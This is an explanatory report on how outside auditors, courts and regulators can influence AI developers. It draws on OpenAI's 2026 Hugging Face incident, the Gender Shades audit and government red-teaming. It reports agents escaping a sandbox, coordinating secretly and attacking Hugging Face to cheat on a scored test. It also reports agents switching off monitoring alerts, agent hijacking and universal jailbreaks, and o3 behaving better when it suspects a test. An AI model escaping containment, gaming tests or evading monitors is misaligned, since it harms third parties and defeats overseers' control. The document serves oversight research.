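# Whether outside auditors and regulators can change what AI developers do without first persuading insiders

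## Who decides inside an AI developer, and what outsiders can do about it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who work on AI policy call these companies developers. Each developer decides which models to train, how its own staff may use them and when to offer them to customers. These decisions affect people who had no say in them. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for a thief. Researchers, campaigners, courts and governments therefore try to influence developers from outside. Outside evaluators test a developer's models or examine its practices. Auditors are outside evaluators who check what a developer claims or does against a stated standard and report a conclusion. Regulators have powers under a law. People in AI governance disagree about whether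 any of this changes what a developer does unless someone inside the company is persuaded first.

In July 2026 AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and asked a judge to order changes to its business practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The same day, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Bonta sued without OpenAI's consent, whereas the examinations exist because OpenAI agreed to them.

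### The decisions and who takes them

Five decisions matter most to outsiders: what to train, whether staff may use a new model for the company's own work (internal deployment), whether to release it, how much to spend on safety, and what to publish. The decision-makers are the executives, board members and team leads who can start, delay or stop these activities. Most insiders (the developer's employees, including its safety staff) do not have that power.

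OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them. Staff report on what a new model can do in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research itself. If the model looks dangerous, a second report covers the safeguards. Both reports go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends a course of action. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the panel's members and chair, and can decide without the panel, which cannot "filibuster". Only the board has more authority. It can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can call for reports.

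The same rules cover training. A model that OpenAI rates Critical, meaning it could introduce an unprecedented kind of severe harm, needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified them. But OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached that level. It did so in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Astra Critical for cybersecurity and described the safeguards for its release.

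OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also covers internal deployment. A model moves from research to use by employees and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each step. The advisory group and the board's committee "may" take part in these reviews, but OpenAI does not promise that they always will. The reviews have some effect, since OpenAI reports that it paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own safety standards.

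The chief executive also controls funding for the safeguards, and the sums can be large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Staffing is harder for outsiders to track. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

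OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments but keeps the right to redact or summarise them, for instance to protect intellectual property. Its framework provides for third-party testing only where OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it.

Anthropic involves more people in one of these decisions. A developer may argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger, or marginal risk, because competitors' models already pose much the same risk. When Anthropic relies partly on that argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company, and they do not run it. Their approval is therefore a real check on management, though Anthropic wrote the requirement itself.

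### The main outside bodies

METR, a non-profit research group, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's programme, is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

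Three government bodies also matter. The UK AI Security Institute recruited technical staff from leading developers to evaluate models, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing and standards body within the Department of Commerce. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has named CAISI among the institutions that can help regulate AI development. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and is the only one of the three whose job includes enforcing a statute against developers.

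### Why outsiders might need an insider

A sceptic can accept that all these bodies do careful work and still doubt that they change anything by themselves. A person can change a decision only if they know about it, have some authority over it, and act before it is final, and outsiders usually meet none of these conditions.

Outsiders tend to learn about incidents late. Developers have often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months afterward, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Even a legal demand may produce little information. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court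 has tested that allegation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

Authority is even scarcer. If OpenAI's own advisory group cannot hold up a release, neither can an outside evaluator with an unfavorable report. Outsiders are also slow. California opened a formal investigation in September, two months after the attack, and sued in November. In that time, OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical, decided on the safeguards for its release and started rewriting its safety framework.

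On this view, outside work matters only if an insider takes it up, so outsiders do best to help such insiders or get hired themselves. Much of the AI safety field has taken this approach. Transformer describes an "inside game" in which people concerned about AI took jobs with developers, in government and at think tanks. It credits researchers inside the companies with winning substantial computing power for alignment research, the effort to make models behave as intended. It also reports the fear of "safetywashing", in which a developer can point to its safety staff's work while it keeps building more powerful models at the same pace.

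The claim is weakest on information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, told it days later. The point about speed also has limits, since a legislature can pass a law before training begins, and that law does not have to catch up with the model. Authority is the hard part, because outsiders need a way to make a chief executive act differently without agreeing.

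### Four routes to a different decision

An outsider has changed a developer's conduct without persuading insiders when the decision-makers act differently but still hold the same view of the risk. A clear example is a chief executive who thinks a model is safe but delays it because a judge told her to. If she delays it because METR's results alarmed her, she has been persuaded. Learning something new about customers or courts doesn't count as persuasion if it leads her to delay the model without changing her view of the danger.

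Outsiders can change a developer's decision in four ways. They can change beliefs about the risk. They can change the decision's consequences for the developer's reputation, customers, investment or legal liability. They can get a legislature to impose a duty. Or they can have someone else make the decision, through a court order or a refusal of permission.

Larch, an invented developer, has a model ready for release in March. An outside evaluator finds that users can get past the safeguards and have the model plan a break-in to a company's network. A complete fix would take two months and lose Larch $80 million in sales. The chief executive puts the chance of a serious attack without the fix at 1%, and such an attack would cost Larch $2 billion. The expected loss from an attack is therefore $20 million, which is less than the $80 million in lost sales, so she plans to release the model without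 the fix.

**Changing beliefs.** The evaluator demonstrates the break-in on a realistic network, and the chief executive raises her estimate to 5%. The expected loss is now $100 million, so she delays the release. This works only if the evaluator can reach her and raise her estimate far enough, because she will go ahead with the release at any estimate below 4%.

**Changing costs.** Now suppose the demonstration leaves her estimate at 1%, but two banks and a hospital group read the evaluator's report and withhold contracts worth $70 million until someone independent confirms the fix. Releasing in March now costs $90 million, including the lost contracts, while delaying costs $80 million. She delays, though she still believes that the evaluator exaggerates. An insurer or an investor could have changed her decision in the same way. But if a rival would take another $20 million of business during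 the delay, releasing in March would again be cheaper. OpenAI's framework allows for a version of this problem. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Outsiders rarely know what an executive privately believes, so they struggle to tell whether a decision reflects changed beliefs or changed incentives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after the Hugging Face attack and a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI linked the programme that followed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between developers and the US government. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi stresses that no one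 was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Worry about the models, worry about reputation and a wish to match a competitor would each explain the decision.

**Imposing a duty.** Suppose instead that a statute requires Larch's model to pass an independent test before release. A chief executive who always obeys the law will delay the release, whatever she thinks of the risk. One who treats fines as a business cost will change her mind only if the fine exceeds $60 million, or $120 million if she sees only a 50% chance of enforcement.

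The content of a legal duty matters as much as the penalty, because requiring a developer to do what it already does mostly produces paperwork. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The legal requirements can explain why OpenAI published the document, without anyone there having changed their mind about risk. But OpenAI says the document explains practices under its existing safety framework, and that some of them go further than the law requires.

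Finally, a judge can take the decision away from Larch's chief executive by forbidding the model's release until the fix has passed a test, or a licensing agency can do so by refusing permission. Her 1% and her $80 million are the same as before, but they no longer determine whether Larch releases the model. She can appeal, and she can keep using the model inside the company if the order covers only its release.

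California is attempting this route by asking a court for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), an order to end what it calls a public nuisance, and civil penalties. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. The filing showed only that an outsider could ask a court for such an order.

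On the last three routes, outsiders have to persuade customers, legislators or judges instead of insiders, and these people need evidence too. Larch's evaluator might give the same report to the chief executive, a bank and a court.

### Being an insider is a matter of degree

Working inside an AI developer combines three things that a person can also have separately: access to information, influence over decisions, and the ability to change the system directly. Access can cover incident reports, training data, plans for the next model, and the model itself, whether by sending it questions or studying its internals. Influence ranges from writing a memo that somebody might read to holding a veto. Changing the system directly means personally altering the code, the training data or the safeguards.

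Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and records of suspicious behaviour, according to thezvi. Ordinary OpenAI employees have the right to request a summary of test results, subject to limits, so Apollo's staff may well see more on this subject than most employees do. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance, and that none of the four organisations can read the internal messaging system. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

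Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so their findings could directly affect how OpenAI trains a model. A board member, by contrast, can help reverse a release but has little direct contact with the model.

Partial insiders, such as outside evaluators, avoid some of the constraints on employees because they need not hold shares in the company or depend on it for a career. Confidentiality terms may still limit what they publish. Where an employee can threaten to resign, an outside evaluator can tell the public that the developer refused to show it something. This bears on the sceptical claim mainly by giving outsiders more information, since a developer can let an evaluator see nearly everything and still give it no say over a release. The developer can also withdraw that access unless a contract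 or law prevents it.

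## Deciding what would count as a changed practice

An evaluator can spend four months inside a developer and learn a great deal without changing what the company does. The effect of outside work shows only in what the developer does afterward. We need to ask whether its conduct changed, whether it would have changed anyway, whether the change needed the decision-makers' agreement, and whether it lasted.

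### How to answer the four questions

When a developer promises to test its models more carefully, only its public statements have changed until it runs the more careful tests. The best evidence of a changed practice is the same measurement taken before and after by someone the developer doesn't employ.

It is harder to know what would have happened anyway. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, delays a release by eight weeks after an outside evaluator reports a flaw. If Larch's engineers were already six weeks behind for unrelated reasons, the evaluator caused only two weeks of the delay. Outsiders rarely see the schedule, so they rely on rougher evidence. They can check the order of events, since a report can't have caused a decision made before anyone at the company knew its findings. They can compare Larch with a similar developer that nobody examined. They can also read Larch's stated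 reasons, though most companies would rather appear responsible than admit they were pressured.

An executive's private beliefs are also hidden, so asking what would have happened if she had refused is more practical. If Larch's chief executive could have ignored the evaluator without consequence, the change depended on her agreement. Refusal would have been expensive if it lost Larch customers, and unlawful if it defied a court order. Her consent may also matter earlier, when the evaluator asks for access to the model or wants to publish a finding.

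How long a change has to last depends on its purpose. A repaired safeguard should last as long as the product it protects. A promise to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous has to last until such a model exists, because before then the developer gives up little by keeping it.

Some changes also cost a developer far more than others. The table ranks them by cost and by how hard they are to reverse, starting with the cheapest.

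| Outcome | Example | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 | Little, and the developer can rewrite it |
| New procedure | Anthropic's rule that its trust must approve some risk decisions | Slower decisions, which may still come out the same way |
| New spending or a repaired safeguard | OpenAI's extra monitoring of its agents | Money, computing power and staff time |
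| Delayed training or release | OpenAI's two-week training pause in summer 2026 | Lost sales and lost time against rivals |
| Shelved or abandoned release | OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | The income from a finished or nearly finished product |

This ranking measures an outsider's power better than it measures safety. A developer is unlikely to give up a product just for show, so an outsider who gets it to do so has probably overcome some resistance. But a cheap repair that keeps thieves out of customers' accounts may protect more people than a two-week pause.

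### The Gender Shades audit

The clearest measurements come from an audit of much simpler systems. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They suspected that the products worked worse for some groups, but existing test sets contained few darker-skinned people. So they built their own from photographs of members of parliament, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces.

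Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They had only black-box access, meaning they could send in photographs and read the answers, as any customer could. In December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that didn't name them, and in February 2018 they published the results with the names.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

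| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |

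All three named companies had reduced their error rates, most of all for darker-skinned women, for whom the rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women and of no lighter-skinned men.

Without the outside measurement, IBM's system would have looked more accurate to the public. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but the re-audit found about 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was more than 99% confident.

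The audit probably contributed to the repairs. All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced theirs. The products also improved most where the audit had found the worst errors, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had made so few errors on lighter-skinned men that there was little left to improve for that group.

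The comparison with Amazon and Kairos has a bigger weakness. Nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Both companies were also exposed to the audit. Kairos had responded to it publicly, which is partly why Raji and Buolamwini chose the company, and Amazon's managers could have read about it in the news. The comparison also can't rule out that Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had planned their updates before they heard from the researchers. The audit probably directed the repairs toward darker-skinned women and sped them up, but nobody can say by how many months.

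The companies could not prevent the test or its publication, so their agreement mattered only for changing the products. Naming several competitors together made doing nothing less attractive, since a company that left its product alone risked looking worse than a rival that had fixed the problem. Outsiders can use the same method on a chatbot that anyone can buy, but not on a model that only the developer's staff can use.

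The repairs were also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms, including on the separate task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A company could reduce its errors on the task the auditors had measured and still sell a product that failed the same people on a different one.

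Much costlier changes came in June 2020. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. But these decisions followed weeks of protest over racial injustice and a long campaign by civil liberties groups, some of which had cited the audit. This makes the audit's effect much harder to isolate here than in the 2018 repairs.

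### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

Government testers have also got developers to repair safeguards, and the developers helped throughout. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US body CAISI looked for weaknesses in OpenAI and Anthropic products under voluntary agreements with both companies.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Its staff found two flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The staff first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then they combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

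UK AISI tested safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to cause biological harm. Its testers would get around a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed product settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous material.

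At Anthropic, both institutes tested a similar set of classifiers before and after release. Most of their findings led to patches or better detection. But when the testers found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests, Anthropic restructured the safeguard because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also credits the testers with improving how the company judges evidence about risk.

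These accounts come mostly from the companies. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says its research led to concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Neither company gave a before-and-after measurement like the error rates for face analysis.

Still, the institutes almost certainly caused these particular repairs, because the companies made each one in response to a specific report. Someone else might have found the same flaws later, since OpenAI also counted more than 5,000 hours of testing in other campaigns and Anthropic pays members of the public who report weaknesses. But UK AISI could see non-public material, such as the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages helped the testers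 find some flaws that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find. Without UK AISI, such flaws might have stayed in the product longer, but fewer criminals could have used them because they were hard to find.

The companies agreed to every step. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says the work benefited from the in-depth access both companies provided. The institutes also had little resistance to overcome, since no developer wants a product that strangers can hijack, and a one-day repair takes little effort. Neither company reported postponing a release because of the findings. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August while UK AISI's testing continued. The collaboration shows that outsiders can tell a willing company something it doesn't know, but not what happens when acting on a finding would mean losing a product.

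Developers have to keep renewing such repairs. By the time Anthropic described the patches, government testers had built an automated system that refined attacks step by step and used it to produce another effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards again. If either side ended the voluntary agreement, the existing repairs would remain, but the testers would stop finding new flaws.

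### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face led to much costlier changes, and their causes are harder to separate. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone, without open internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them instead communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

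Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July, and its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. California's complaint alleges instead that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face about the escape. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

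The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR had publicly argued that independent researchers should investigate serious incidents of this kind, or at least review the developer's investigation. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

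The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid what they were doing. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say publicly if it removed anything important.

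The investigators clearly changed what OpenAI did in at least one respect. For most of their work, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected. They wrote in a draft that this material was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

Even so, the transcripts were too long to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the humans sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also worried that a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and acknowledged that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, which they published on 26 August.

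Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers in any task where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece under stricter controls.

On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

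The new monitoring uses computing power and also gives staff a procedure to follow. Automated systems check what the models are doing and alert staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra as well.

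The attack is the best-supported cause of OpenAI's restrictions that summer. The first ones came immediately afterward, and OpenAI cites the attack as a reason for the training pause. It calls the attack a "warning shot", which suggests that its executives had become more worried, although a company facing public criticism has other reasons to use such language.

OpenAI also gives a second reason, which had nothing to do with outsiders. Early evidence suggested that Astra, then in development, might be good enough at cyberattacks to reach the company's Critical level. Earlier in August, OpenAI had said it was pausing some work because of Astra's abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some of the delay might therefore have happened without the attack.

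The investigators' published report cannot have caused the training pause, because it appeared eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI had received two earlier versions by then, so the findings could have reached executives privately. But the investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's planned remedies, and training was not among their seven questions. Their work more plausibly influenced what came later. OpenAI drew on it for its own technical report, and it may have informed the standards that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

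Press coverage fits the timing better, since it began in July. It may have made delay more attractive by embarrassing the company in front of customers and investors, but no public evidence shows whether the company acted out of embarrassment or alarm. California didn't serve OpenAI with an investigative subpoena until October, the month before it sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The subpoena and lawsuit therefore couldn't have caused the August pause, but fear of legal action might have, since executives can anticipate a lawsuit long before anyone files one.

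In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. The security team closed one route and rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. Employees had seen part of the danger about six weeks before the attack, but having that information was not enough because they didn't convey its significance to the people in charge of the response.

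No court or regulator had ordered OpenAI to pause, so the change depended on its executives' agreement. Events probably persuaded them more than any evaluator did. Among outsiders, Hugging Face has the strongest claim to have made a difference, because it discovered the attack and announced it without needing OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's own alert might have exposed the agents a few days later, but the public might then have had to rely on OpenAI to disclose what had happened.

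The two-week training pause was temporary from the start, but the monitoring was meant to continue. According to the Associated Press's account of California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A developer can keep a safeguard in place after its models have learned to evade it, so outsiders who want to know whether a change has lasted need to test whether the safeguard still works.

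### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can also withdraw a commitment. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI explains. On 24 February 2026, 29 months later, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained this pledge.

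Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy passage that makes this argument. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

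Another reason Anthropic gave, according to Firstpost, was that governments had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth, while discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. The company also wanted more room for judgement. The old policy required training to stop at a set threshold unless Anthropic could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member compared such a rule to tying oneself to the mast.

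The argument about competitors has some force, because if rivals would continue at the same speed, a pause by Anthropic alone might delay dangerous models very little and leave their development to companies that care less about safety. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge. A promise to pause restrains a company most when pausing puts it at the greatest disadvantage, which is when rivals are moving fast. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise under the conditions in which outsiders had most reason to want it.

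The new policy gives outsiders something in return, including regular risk reports and a procedure for external reviewers to examine them. These could make Anthropic's decisions easier to criticise, but they do not commit the company to stop.

People outside Anthropic who had relied on the pledge had no vote on its removal. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions after that one, up to 8 July. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it also means the policy shows what Anthropic intends now and is a poor guide to what it will do in two years. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like this one were a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. A developer can drop a commitment from its own policy whenever it likes, but it needs the legislature to remove one that has become law.

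## Getting enough access to test a developer's claims

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and see whether a promise is still there. Claims about a model are harder to check, because most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. If Larch, the invented developer, says that its new model won't help customers break into networks, an outside evaluator can test that claim only as far as Larch allows.

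*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. A shortage of one is hard to make up for with more of another. An evaluator with a week can't study a thousand pages of internal test results. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions and read its answers would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave), even with a complete copy of the training data.

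### What each kind of access can show

Black-box access is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous. If the evaluator asks Larch's model for a break-in plan and gets one that works, Larch's claim is false. A refusal proves much less, because it could mean that the model can't plan a break-in, that it was trained to refuse, or that a classifier blocked the request. In the last two cases, an attacker who gets around the training or the classifier still gets the plan.

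Developers can help evaluators tell whether a model lacks an ability or is only being kept from showing it, without revealing the model's internals. They can switch off the classifiers that block responses, or give evaluators access to a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. They can also share the raw chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. If the model writes that it knows the method but shouldn't share it, it is refusing despite having the ability. But the written reasoning may leave things out.

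Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case against relying on questions and answers in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert summarise the argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they try. They may also misidentify why a model gave an answer, because they don't know how the developer designed the model. Casper and colleagues concluded that a rigorous audit may need white-box access and information about how the developer trained the model.

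Some useful methods fall between black-box and white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues call them grey-box. One is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples. Suppose Larch's model refuses every request for a network break-in plan, but writes good plans after training on a few hundred examples of obedient answers to harmless questions. The examples contained nothing about networks, so the model already had the knowledge. This test matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves, because they could remove the refusals in the same way.

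A developer can also reveal log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose Larch's model has a one in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply by agreeing to a dangerous request. An evaluator who sees only the replies would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An evaluator with log-probabilities could calculate the probability from a single query. This works for the opening words of a reply but helps much less with a task that takes the model thousands of steps.

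With white-box access, evaluators can also read and change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. They can build a probe, a small program that learns which patterns in these numbers go with lying, and use it to look for those patterns in new answers. They can suppress a pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also search for attacks systematically using gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or to the model would alter the output.

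Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing a model only through its inputs and outputs to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison slightly overstates what current tools can reveal, since Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. The evidence for white-box testing also comes mainly from openly available models because, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model by January 2026. A probe of a model's internals may find no sign of deception because it was built to detect the wrong pattern.

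Evaluators also need to know what the developer did with its own results. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes how a reviewer can use documents for this, for example to find that a test of bioweapons ability really measures general knowledge of microbiology. But documents describe how a system should work, and the running system may differ. Evaluators therefore need logs to see what models did, and staff to explain what the logs leave out. No test of a finished model could have revealed that OpenAI employees had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

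### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator gives Larch's model 300 break-in tasks and it refuses them all. If the model helped with 1% of such tasks and the runs were independent, it would refuse all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A model with a higher failure rate would do so less often, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. At that rate, a million such requests would still produce 10,000 break-in plans.

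The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the evaluator would need many more runs to show that it is lower. The highest rate that the test can't rule out is approximately three divided by the number of clean runs. Larch's evaluator would need 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above one failure in 10,000, and 3 million to rule out a rate above one in a million.

Time matters partly because longer testing can rule out rarer failures. If each task takes two hours and the evaluator can run 100 at once, it can finish 8,400 in a week. If none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 360 per million uses. Four weeks of testing without a failure would lower that limit to about 90.

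The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. An evaluator who rewords one request 300 times learns little more than she would by sending it once. Attackers pick the requests they think will work and try again when they fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Models that recognise tests

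The calculation also depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same way with an evaluator as with a customer. Recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When the researchers removed the passages of o3's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is good evidence that the suspicion of a test caused the better behaviour. The experiment required more than black-box access, since an ordinary user can't edit a model's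 reasoning.

These rates show that a test can understate a problem by nearly half. They come from experiments on covert behaviour, so they don't predict how often o3 would act covertly for ordinary customers.

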